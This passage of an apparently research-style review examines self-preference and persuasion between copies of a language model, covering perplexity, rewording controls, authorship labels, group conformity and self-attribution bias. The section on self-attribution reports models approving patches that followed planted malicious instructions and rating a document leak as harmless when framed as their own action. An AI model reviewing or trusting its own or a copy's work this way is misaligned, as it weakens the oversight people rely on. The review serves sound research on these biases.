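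Experiments that compare authors should therefore control the length of their arguments. Nikeghbal's team fixed the number of sentences but not the number of words, and Laustsen's team let the explanations differ threefold in length. Part of any author's apparent persuasiveness in those experiments may come from length, and the additive model removes that effect only if length affects all readers equally.

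### Arguments written by people

Including arguments written by people would show whether a reader favours model text in general, but these are expensive to collect, and both Nikeghbal's and Laustsen's teams used only model-written ones. In the Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues, people wrote all 6,032 replies, so there was no model-written reply to compare with. The models also had no answer of their own to change.

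The experiment shows that different things persuade models and people. Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade the human posters (odds ratio 1.15, where 1 means no effect) and less likely to persuade the models (0.91). The models also agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with the humans.

If models are more easily persuaded by text similar to what they have just read, a model could be more easily persuaded by a copy of itself, since the copy's argument would share vocabulary with the answer the model has already written in the conversation. The Reddit data can't test this because people wrote all the posts and replies.

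None of these experiments compares human and model arguments of equal quality. Such a comparison would need people and models to argue for the same options from the same facts at the same length, and outside readers to measure how persuasive each set is. It would also need arguments by a third model, to account for the general preference for model-written text that Laurito's team found.

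## Rewording an argument to hide its author

Two models arguing for the same supplier choose different points and word them differently. The experiments on unlabelled arguments kept both differences, so even if the reader had clearly been more persuaded by its own model's arguments, the results would not have shown whether the points or the wording was responsible. Having a third model reword both arguments, the control suggested at the start, can separate the two effects.

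In the earlier example, the purchasing agent switched in 30% of trials for its own model's paragraphs and 24% for the other company's. Outside readers switched in 27% and 23%, which left a premium of 2 points. Suppose a third model rewords all the paragraphs, and the agent now switches in 27% and 24% of trials and the outside readers in 26% and 23%. Both gaps are 3 points, so the premium is gone, and the wording had carried all of it:

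wording effect = premium with the original texts − premium with the reworded texts

The outside readers must also see the reworded versions, because rewording can make a paragraph better or worse. Here it narrowed the outside readers' gap by 1 point. An experimenter who looked only at the agent would see its gap fall from 6 points to 3 and attribute 3 points to familiar wording instead of 2.

Rewording both authors' paragraphs with a third model removes both styles, so if the agent still finds its own model's paragraphs more persuasive, the difference comes from the content. Rewording only the agent's own model's paragraphs makes them less familiar, but a poor rewrite would then weaken only those paragraphs. The experimenter can also have the agent's own model reword the rival's paragraphs to put the rival's points into familiar words. If the difference comes from wording, the agent should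 then find both sets of paragraphs about equally persuasive. This is the only design in which a model under test should do the rewriting. In the others, the rewriter should come from a developer that supplies none of the authors or readers, because a reader may favour text from any model in its family.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of how familiar a text is to a model is perplexity, which is low when the model could have predicted each word from the words before it. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

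perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives each of the last four words of "Its parcels often arrive late" a probability of 0.5. The perplexity of those words is 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely words each time. Replacing "late" with "tardily", which the model gives a probability of 0.001, raises the perplexity to 9.5. The effect is smaller in longer texts. Two such swaps raise the perplexity of a 20-word sentence from 2 to 3.7, but that of a 100-word paragraph only to 2.3.

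Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour their own text because it has low perplexity, meaning that the judge finds it unsurprising. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. For six open models, they sorted pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's. Four of the six favoured the less surprising reply more strongly than people did. For four judges, pairs that included the judge's own reply gave similar results to pairs that didn't, at the same difference in perplexity. So these judges seem to have favoured their own replies only because they found them unsurprising, and to have favoured equally unsurprising replies by other models just as much.

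The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed a reply's perplexity while keeping its content. It also leaves out GPT-4, which had the largest bias of the eight judges in the study, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The size of GPT-4's bias is also uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply and only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. But people preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and some of the 278 votes against it were probably careless, in which case disagreeing with them isn't bias.

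Newer work suggests that familiarity grows with a model's size and training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo 3, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, the difference at first appeared only for text in the model's own turn. Later training extended it to text in the user's turn, where another agent's argument would normally appear. A persuasion study that used only small models could therefore miss an effect of familiarity.

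Perplexity also depends on what the model has read before the text. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), perplexity did not reliably distinguish Llama models' own text from other text when the model had not seen the prompt that produced the text. In a persuasion study, the experimenter should measure an argument's perplexity with the question and the reader's first answer already in context.

### Two synonyms in the judge's own answer

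*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) changed the wording directly. Five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and three Llamas, answered multiple-choice questions about passages of about 4,200 words, giving a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed. They concentrated on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. The three larger judges did much worse on these cases than on the others. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave its own answers a win rate of 73% against the other models, but their true win rate was 66%.

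In the first experiment, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words of the judge's own reason with synonyms. The judges then chose their own wrong answers less often, and they also became worse at identifying which answer was theirs. The same happened with four more judges:

| Judge | Chose the correct rival answer, before → after | Recognised its own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
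| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The synonyms might have made the answers worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs, with the same swapped words, to judges that had written neither answer. All the judges changed their verdicts much more when the swapped words were in their own answer. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers, in random order and without labels. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers found no difference in quality across the 2,500 judgments. A sample of that size would reveal a preference of somewhere between 2 and 4 points for one version, so the synonyms can't have done much damage that people would notice.

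But people and models may notice different things. In the Reddit experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between human and model judgments of a reply depended on how its author wrote it. The judges that wrote neither answer are therefore the more useful control, and a persuasion study should have the same one.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked by making the judge less able to recognise its own answer. They also report a correlation of 0.63 between the judge recognising an answer as its own and preferring it, across 6,669 cases in which its own answer was wrong. The correlation may have another cause, since a judge that rates an answer highly may both choose it and label it as its own.

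The table also fits their explanation poorly. Mistral's choices changed the most, by 6.7 points, although it had almost never recognised its own answers before the rewording. The mismatch is larger in their test on programming problems. Qwen3-Coder rewrote the judge's code in a different style, and Mahbub and Feng discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output changed. When the rival solution came from GPT-3.5 and was correct, Llama 3.3 70B chose it 22.7% of the time before the restyling and 54.5% after. It recognised about 14% of its own solutions both before and after. Familiarity explains these cases better, because unusual words or code can make a text less familiar even to a judge that never recognised it as its own. Two synonyms can considerably change the perplexity of a short reason.

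The synonyms also made some judges less likely to choose their own correct answers. Over all cases, whether the judge's own answer was right or wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, while DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

### A full paraphrase by the judge

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge. Judges became better at identifying their own answer and chose it more often when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng had expected the shared style to weaken self-preference more than two synonyms do.

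Mahbub and Feng explain this by saying that with no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually the one it had given itself. Alternatively, the judge may have weakened the rival's answer by paraphrasing it badly, since it was restating a reason for an option it had rejected. The reported checks with outside judges and human readers were for the synonyms, so they don't rule out damage from a full paraphrase. Mahbub and Feng also didn't test rewording both answers.

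A third experiment set agreement against style. On questions where the judge had picked a wrong option and the rival the correct one, each model wrote a reason for the other's option. The judge then chose between its original option, supported by the rival's reason, and the rival's option, supported by the reason the judge had written. The three stronger judges moved towards the rival's correct option, while the two weaker judges moved towards their own wrong option.

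Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign that stronger models recognise their own writing and prefer it even against their earlier choice. The author effect from the crossed tables can explain both results without any self-preference. Stronger models probably write better reasons, so a strong judge facing weaker rivals would favour its own reasons and a weak judge would favour its rivals'. Giving the same crossed pairs to judges that wrote neither reason would settle which explanation is right.

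This experiment is the closest of the three to persuasion between copies, because the judge reads an argument in its own words against its own answer. When a copy argues for a supplier that the purchasing agent has rejected, the agent already disagrees with it, so only the copy's wording and choice of points can help persuade the agent.

### The same style for both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, reworded both answers with one outside model. Their judges compared answers to 500 everyday requests, and they defined bias as

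bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − win rate that a panel of strong models gave those answers

DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, so the researchers removed it from the panel for this test. The table gives each judge's bias in points. The two Llama models are base models, trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants.

| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
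|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The bias fell for all four judges, by about 60% for the Llamas and by 30% to 40% for the Qwens. But with 500 requests, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so only the small Llama's fall is clearly larger than chance. The two large judges had little bias to begin with. The best-supported conclusion is that style accounts for a large part of one weak judge's self-preference, and that some bias remains after restyling.

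The check on meaning was also weak. The researchers converted Llama 3.1 70B's original answers and the rewritten versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then plotted them and showed that the two sets overlapped. Two paragraphs about the same supplier would overlap on such a plot even if one had lost its best reason.

These results seem to contradict Mahbub and Feng's, where paraphrasing increased self-preference. But their judge reworded only the rival's answer, whereas here an outside model reworded both. The tasks also differ. A judge comparing answers to a factual question can rely on its own view of which is right when style no longer helps, while everyday requests give it less to agree or disagree with. Choosing a supplier falls somewhere between these tasks, so neither result reliably predicts how rewording would affect the purchasing agent.

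### Whether models recognise their own unlabelled text

Rewording makes an argument both less familiar and harder to recognise. If models can't recognise their own text, any extra persuasiveness of their own arguments that disappears after rewording must have come from familiarity.

*Know Thyself?* is the most pessimistic test. Ten models read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500, and each model had written a tenth of them. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, while answering "no" every time would have scored 90%. In their reasoning, the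 models associated good writing with a few famous names.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, explain why earlier studies disagreed. They tested 21 models on summaries of how-to articles, conversation, safety questions and code, using different question formats. Models recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. Models also tended to claim whichever text seemed better, so strong models scored well against weak ones, and weak models scored below chance against strong ones. In the paired format, choosing the better text and choosing one's own text shared 61% to 89% of their variance.

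To remove this effect, the researchers estimated how accurate each model would be against an equally strong rival, using a public ranking based on human votes. Chance is 50% in both columns:

| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
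| DeepSeek 3.1 | 52% | 50% |
| Average of 23 configurations | 60% | 54% |

A reader that sees only one argument is in the situation shown in the last column, where most models are close to guessing. The researchers also asked the models directly about authorship, whereas a reader deciding about a supplier has no reason to wonder who wrote the argument. Recognition is therefore unlikely to cause a premium for most of these models, though Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 may be exceptions.

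A model's ability to recognise its own text seems to affect which answers it prefers. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers to 805 instructions. Two of the three moved their own answers up, by as much as 0.76 places, while the smallest model usually moved its own down. Models trained to claim a different model's text moved that model's answers up instead, by 1.14 places in one case. This is better evidence than the fine-tuning experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, because ranking many answers is a different task from the one used in training. The experiment still measures preference rather than persuasion, and most of the models could not recognise their own text before the training.

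Llama 3.1 70B seems to recognise its own writing much better in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026). It claimed its own one-sentence news summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and human-written ones with a probability near zero. But it claimed its base model's summaries about as confidently, so it may have been recognising a general type of text. It also denied writing famous passages it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence. These passages are highly predictable to the model, so low surprise alone isn't enough to make it claim authorship.

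In the same experiment, the ordinary Llama claimed summaries that Llama had written in the voice of a librarian with a probability of 0.89, but the probability fell to 0.05 for summaries in the voice of a pirate, although the same weights had produced both. A model may therefore find text that a copy of itself wrote under an unusual system prompt as unfamiliar as another model's. Measuring the full premium requires giving the author and the reader the same system prompt.

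Partial rewording may be easier to notice. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another rewrite part of it, then asked the first model which part had changed. All six models tested did better than chance, though how much better depended on the pair of models. An experimenter should therefore either reword the whole argument or treat two-word swaps as a test of sensitivity rather than a disguise.

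Published recognition rates go out of date quickly. The models in St. Amand's study date from 2025 or earlier, and models have become better at telling machine-written text from human text since the older of them came out. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs reports that GPT and Claude models were 62–71% accurate at this in the spring and summer of 2025 and more than 90% accurate by early 2026, on a set of 100 examples. It is harder for a model to tell its own text from another model's, but the improvement is a reason to run a recognition test on the readers and arguments of each new study.

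### Rewording arguments in a persuasion study

These experiments all measure judging, and no published experiment appears to have reworded arguments to hide their author and then measured whether readers changed their minds. Nikeghbal and colleagues varied an argument's length, author and stated author, but not its wording. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses several paraphrases of its persuasive messages and measures whether a model reverses a yes-or-no answer, but the paraphrases aren't used to hide an author. The closest experiment is the relay that Zhao's team ran, in which Llama's restatement of Hunyuan's argument persuaded Hunyuan about as often as the original did. Llama could change the points as well as the words, so even that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

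A study that fills this gap needs a stricter check on meaning than a map of similar texts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a good procedure for reworded questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts under a list of details it had to keep. Two models from other developers then separately judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected on any point, without repairing it, which left 262. They never looked at the tested models' answers when deciding what to keep. For arguments, the judges should also list the points in each version and compare the lists. If one author's argument fails, the experimenter should drop the other author's argument on that question too, so that both sets cover the same questions.

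A reworded argument can keep its meaning but become more or less persuasive. The prompt in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) tells the rewriter to keep the same level of persuasion, which is worth copying but doesn't ensure that the rewriter succeeds. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, casual feedback without reasoning was more persuasive than a full rebuttal, so a rewriter that only makes the tone more casual could change the outcome. Keeping the length and tone the same helps, and the outside readers' switching rates show how much persuasiveness has changed. Using two rewriters from different developers would show whether the result depends on one rewriter's style.

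The experimenter also has to confirm that the rewording hid the author. After rewording, both authors' arguments should have about the same perplexity under the reading model, and that model should do no better than chance at identifying which arguments its own model wrote. If a perplexity gap remains, any extra persuasive effect of its own model's arguments could still come from their wording.

Nikeghbal's team has published its arguments and the readers' responses, so a third model could reword the ten-sentence arguments and the same seven readers could answer again. Qwen3.5 4B is the most promising reader to start with, because it had the largest gap in that experiment between its own model's arguments and other models'.

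## Changing only the stated author

An attribution swap changes only the stated author of an argument, whereas rewording the argument hides who wrote it. If the model's answer changes after a swap, the new attribution caused it, because the argument's quality and the familiarity of its wording stay the same. The self-label effect is the change in response when the model itself is named as the author.

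A full design also varies who really wrote the text. Suppose the purchasing agent reads paragraphs by its own model and by another company's model, each with no label and with two different labels. The unlabelled rates are the 30% and 24% used before, and the labelled ones are invented for this example:

| True author | No label | "You wrote this" | "Another model wrote this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | 30% | 35% | 27% |
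| Other company's model | 24% | 29% | 21% |

The four labelled cells form a 2 by 2 design, which gives three results:

label effect = average under the self-label − average under the other label = 32 − 24 = 8 points

true-author effect = average for own text − average for the other text = 31 − 25 = 6 points

interaction = label effect on own text − label effect on the other text = 8 − 8 = 0

An interaction above zero would mean that the self-label works better when it is true, perhaps because the reader notices a false one. Compared with no label, the self-label adds 5 points and the other label subtracts 3, which accounts for the 8-point difference between them. Subtracting the outside readers' 4-point gap from the true-author effect leaves a premium of 2 points, as before. The label effect needs no such correction, because each text is compared with itself under different labels.

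### The same selections under two labels

Chae and colleagues ran this design on their matched pairs of story-element sets, with 40 pairs for each judge. The judge scored each set individually, three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with the label "another language model". Neither label named a brand.

Labeling an argument as the model's own raised scores by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, compared with the other label. The true author made a difference of 0.02 points, and the interaction between label and true author was −0.01. The matching had ensured that the true author would make little difference.

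All ten judges scored sets higher under the self-label than under the other label. On average, the self-label raised scores by about 0.15 relative to no label and the other label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the effect was a penalty for sets labelled as another model's. Six judges showed both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised the scores of self-labelled sets, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of other-labelled sets by 0.34 and did not change those of self-labelled sets. An experiment that compared only the self-label with no label would have found no bias in GPT-5.5.

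The effect was smaller and less uniform on research proposals. Ten models wrote 90 proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in one style, and the same ten models judged them on 10-point scales. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. Judges may expect more novel ideas to be harder to carry out, in which case a belief that their own work is more novel would explain both shifts. Because a self-label can raise some ratings and lower others, the purchasing agent might find a self-labelled paragraph more original but less practical, and switch supplier no more often.

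### A label on an argument against the reader's answer

The flip-rate experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues comes closer to persuasion. Its self-label was the note telling the reader that it had written the argument in an earlier session, when asked the same question. The table averages over the four argument lengths, and the last column gives the rise in log-odds, calculated from the two rates:

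| Reader | No label | Self-label | Rise (points) | Rise (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 | 0.21 |
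| Mean | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 | |

Every reader gave up more correct answers when the argument was labelled as its own. The small Llama had little room to increase because it was already near its ceiling, but it moved more than Gemma in log-odds. The average increase of 7.1 points is several times the rough premium of 1.6 points for unlabelled arguments in the same experiment.

This result can't show that the reader trusts itself more than others, because no version of the note named another model. Attributing the reasoning to a different model might have raised the flip rate just as much. The note was also misleading. The model had been told to defend a wrong option, but a reader that believed the note would conclude that it had once considered the question and reached a different answer, which would give any reader a reason to doubt its current answer. The note also attributed the reasoning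 to "you" in an earlier session, which describes the reader's own past. A message from a copy comes from the copy's current conversation, possibly with different instructions.

Wang and Koch supply part of the missing control by changing the stated author of a position, with no argument attached. On 78 moral dilemmas, they told each model that a position it had not chosen was its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. They counted how often the model switched to rating that position as more probable than its original one. GPT-4o switched in 91% of trials when the position was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. For DeepSeek V3.2 the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. All five models that the researchers class as newer, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also switched more often when the position was supposedly their own than when it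 was another AI's, but the gap was only 5 to 27 percentage points, against 31 to 74 in the three older models.

Much of the effect depended on the self-label's wording. The label began "Note that your previous answer was", and Wang and Koch removed "Note that", "your" or both on 20 of the dilemmas. Qwen 3.7 Max adopted the planted position in 36% of trials with "your" alone, 33% with both and 10% with neither. GPT-4o adopted it in 81% of trials with the full phrase, 24% with "your" alone and 13% with "Note that" alone. The note in Nikeghbal's experiment also contained "Note" and "you", so a small change of wording might have given a different average.

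The stated source mattered less once the model had switched positions. When Wang and Koch then argued for its original position, GPT-4o kept the new one about 24% of the time, whichever source they had named.

Telling a model that it wrote a statement can also lower its agreement with it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on political and health topics, under ten descriptions of the source. Three of the four agreed slightly less with statements attributed to themselves than with unlabelled ones, and o3-mini agreed slightly more. Unlabelled agreement was above 90% on average, which left little room for a label to raise it. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, revealing who had written each answer also slightly reduced the judges' bias.

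### Labels that name a group

A model might favour a copy of itself simply because it counts as one of its own kind. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested this in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. Twelve open-weight models answered questions with a single correct answer after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong one. The researchers made up those answers and changed only the description of the participants. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model switched from the answer it gave alone to the group's wrong one.

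With no labels, conformity was 13.3%. It rose to 16.7% when the participants belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. The researchers used three kinds of group:

| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
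| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Average, reasoning step by step | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The rise for the model's own family was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.09). This was because one small Llama model conformed in 41% of unlabelled trials and less often under every label. Without that model, the rise was 4.4 points and statistically significant.

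Arbitrary colour labels produced the largest gap. A line about Group Blue shifted conformity by 12 points, while a line about the reader's own model family shifted it by 9.5, so a self-label effect need not come from shared weights. A study that attributes the effect to shared weights should include an arbitrary group as a further control. As with Chae's judges, distrust of outsiders was the larger part of the effect, with a loss of 5.6 points against a gain of 3.5.

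Step-by-step reasoning cut the average gap between the groups from 9.1 points to 2.5, and the remaining shifts were significant only for the colours. Some of that reduction occurred because reasoning made the models conform less to everyone. Without labels, their conformity rate fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. In log-odds, the gap fell by a little over half, from 0.89 to 0.40.

The researchers also added one participant who gave the correct answer. When this dissenter came from the other group, the model conformed to a wrong majority from its own group 21.4% of the time, more than with no dissenter. A dissenter from the model's own group made almost no difference. Labels about trustworthiness had a larger effect than group labels. Conformity was 19.6% when the wrong majority was described as "safety-aligned" and 6.2% when it was described as lacking this credential. In all these tests the participants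 gave bare answers, so the experiment can't show how much a label matters when the reader also has an argument to assess.

### Authorship implied by the conversation

A text's position in a conversation can also indicate who wrote it, because anything in the model's own turns looks like its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code patches and of actions such as forwarding confidential emails. They presented the same item either in the user's turn of a new conversation or as something the model had just done.

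Models rated items more favourably when the conversation implied that the models had produced them. In one setting, a model became five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when asked as a follow-up to its own action.

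GPT-5 judged its own patches less accurately when it rated them in the conversation where it wrote them. The probability that it rated a working patch above a broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the turn after writing the patches, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in the same reply. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the probability was 0.99 in all formats. So the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the text, an interaction that Chae's team did not find. GPT-5 also caught the errors in a new conversation, which rules out the simpler explanation that it overlooks the same errors twice.

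Stating the author in words affected ratings much less than the conversation's layout did. On insecure patches, ratings under "your action", "another model's" and no author were typically within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. This is fairly close to Chae's result, since 0.43 on a 7-point scale corresponds to about 0.7 on this one. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias from the conversation's layout, unlike the bias from Soffer's group labels.

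Most messages from a copy arrive in the user's turn or as tool output, so this bias mainly affects a model that reviews its own work. It could also affect copies in systems that pass a whole conversation from one instance to another, because the first instance's messages would appear in the second one's own turns. In an experiment, every argument should appear in the same place in the conversation, whatever its label.

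### Human and AI labels

Experiments that label a text as human or machine-made have had different results on which one models prefer. In *The human-authorship halo*, 13 models chose between a literary passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's version. They chose GPT-4's passage 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels and 64% when the researchers swapped the labels. The two labelled conditions differed by 34 points, compared with 14 points among 556 people. Swapping changes the labels on both passages, so the 34-point gap is larger than the effect of changing one label would be. The bias was about the same size when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they described the AI as award-winning.

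Results were different for reasoning tasks. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments containing logical fallacies. People were more likely to fall for them when the label named a human author, while the labels had comparatively little effect on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The effect of labelling a source as human can also depend on the kind of person named. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that nine friends, nine human experts or nine other language models had all given the same answer. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it came from experts and 16.0% when it came from other models. Friends had about as much influence as other models. When one person and one language model disagreed, a model that changed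 its answer sided with the person in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task, if the person was an expert, but in only 28% to 40% if the person was a friend.

In Soffer's experiment, by contrast, models conformed more to a wrong majority of AI assistants than to a wrong majority of humans. The results are consistent if models respond to how competent a label makes the author seem at the task. A human label suggests talent in literature, an expert label suggests knowledge of facts, and an unnamed study participant suggests neither, so group membership could matter. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it implies that "a person wrote this" is a poor neutral baseline for measuring a self-label effect.

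### Which label to use

Each possible label carries information besides the fact of authorship:

| Stated author | What else the reader may infer |
|---|---|
| "You, in an earlier session" | It once reached a different answer, and should be consistent |
| "Another instance of your model" | The author is a teammate or superior, and makes similar errors |
| A brand name | The brand's reputation, if the reader knows which brand it is |
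| "An AI model" | The author is of its own kind, with some typical level of skill |
| "A person" | The author is the user, an expert or a layperson |
| No label | Whatever it assumes by default, perhaps a human |

Among author labels, brand names have the least predictable effects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark four documents he had written, changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude". On a 10-point scale, Gemini scored documents with its own brand an average of 0.05 points higher than those with a rival's, while Claude scored its own brand 0.10 lower and GPT scored its own 0.04 lower. Claude's effect varied widely by document, from −0.56 on a book chapter to +0.75 on an exam answer.

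Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts that the three models had written. Labelling a text from the judge's own family with the judge's brand instead of a rival's raised the score by 0.16 points for Gemini and by 0.02 each for GPT and Claude. When the texts had no label, and after adjusting for author and judge effects, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points too high and Gemini 0.55 too high, while Claude scored its own 0.28 too low. So for current models judging ordinary prose, a brand in a filename influences scores much less than the text itself.

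The label's effect also depended on how the judge received the filename. When Popov included it in the prompt, a Claude label raised Claude's mark for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a different software setup the corresponding marks were 5.57 and 5.58, and when Claude opened the file itself they were 4.77 and 4.49. A label effect measured in a bare prompt may therefore not carry over to an agent that reads files.

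Naming a brand as the author can also affect a model's judgement through the views the model associates with that brand. When Germani and Spitale showed DeepSeek's model a statement by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's independence, it reported 50% agreement. When they attributed the same statement to DeepSeek, agreement fell to 0%, and the reason the model gave was that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

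For a study of copies, the most realistic label is "another instance of the same model as you". None of these experiments used it; the closest was Soffer's description of participants as models of the reader's family "like you". The natural comparison is "a model from a different developer", placed at the same point in the same sentence, with both labels used on both authors' texts. An arbitrary group label would show how much of the effect comes from group membership alone, and a note that the author is unknown would show the effect of mentioning an author at all. Adding "you, in an earlier session" would link the results to the existing ones. Popov's label effects differed so much between documents that the study needs many different arguments, not just repeated runs of a few.

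### How much weight a copy deserves

A self-label effect is a mistake only if the label should not have mattered. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, offer a way to think about this. They treat an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the probability of an answer is its count divided by the total. When an agent sees its own last answer and a peer's, each adds a weight to the matching count. If the two disagree, the agent's tendency to follow the peer rather than itself is

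gap = (belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own + peer's weight − own weight) / total after the update

Suppose the purchasing agent has a count of 6 for the cheaper supplier and 4 for the expensive one, and a copy argues for the expensive one. If the copy's argument and the opposing argument each have a weight of 1, the gap is (4 − 6 + 0)/12, or −0.17, so the agent leans towards the cheaper supplier. If the copy's argument has a weight of 3 instead, the gap is (4 − 6 + 2)/14 = 0, and the agent is equally likely to choose either.

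Choi and colleagues tested debates between five agents running on the same model. They hold that each agent should, on average, be as likely to follow a peer as itself, because only the label distinguishes them. For Qwen2.5 32B on general-knowledge questions, the gap between these two likelihoods was 0.61 in favour of the peer, and it fell to 0.02 when the researchers removed the "self" and "peer" labels. Following the peer too much was far more common than sticking too closely to one's own answer. In Nikeghbal's experiment, by contrast, text labelled as the reader's own gained influence. The debate format may explain the difference by inviting agents to revise their earlier answers, but no experiment has run both set-ups on the same models.

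When two copies of a model disagree, their answers deserve equal weight, but agreement between copies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models, because copies share errors. Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If an independent model with the same accuracy agrees with it, the chance that both are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If a copy gives the same answer 90% of the time, both are right on 65% of questions and both wrong on 25%, so agreement raises the chance only to 0.65/0.90, or 72%. If the other model disagrees, the two answers are equally likely to be right, whether that model is a copy or independent. Copies can agree more than 90% of the time, as Gemma 3 27B did on sarcasm in Laustsen's data.

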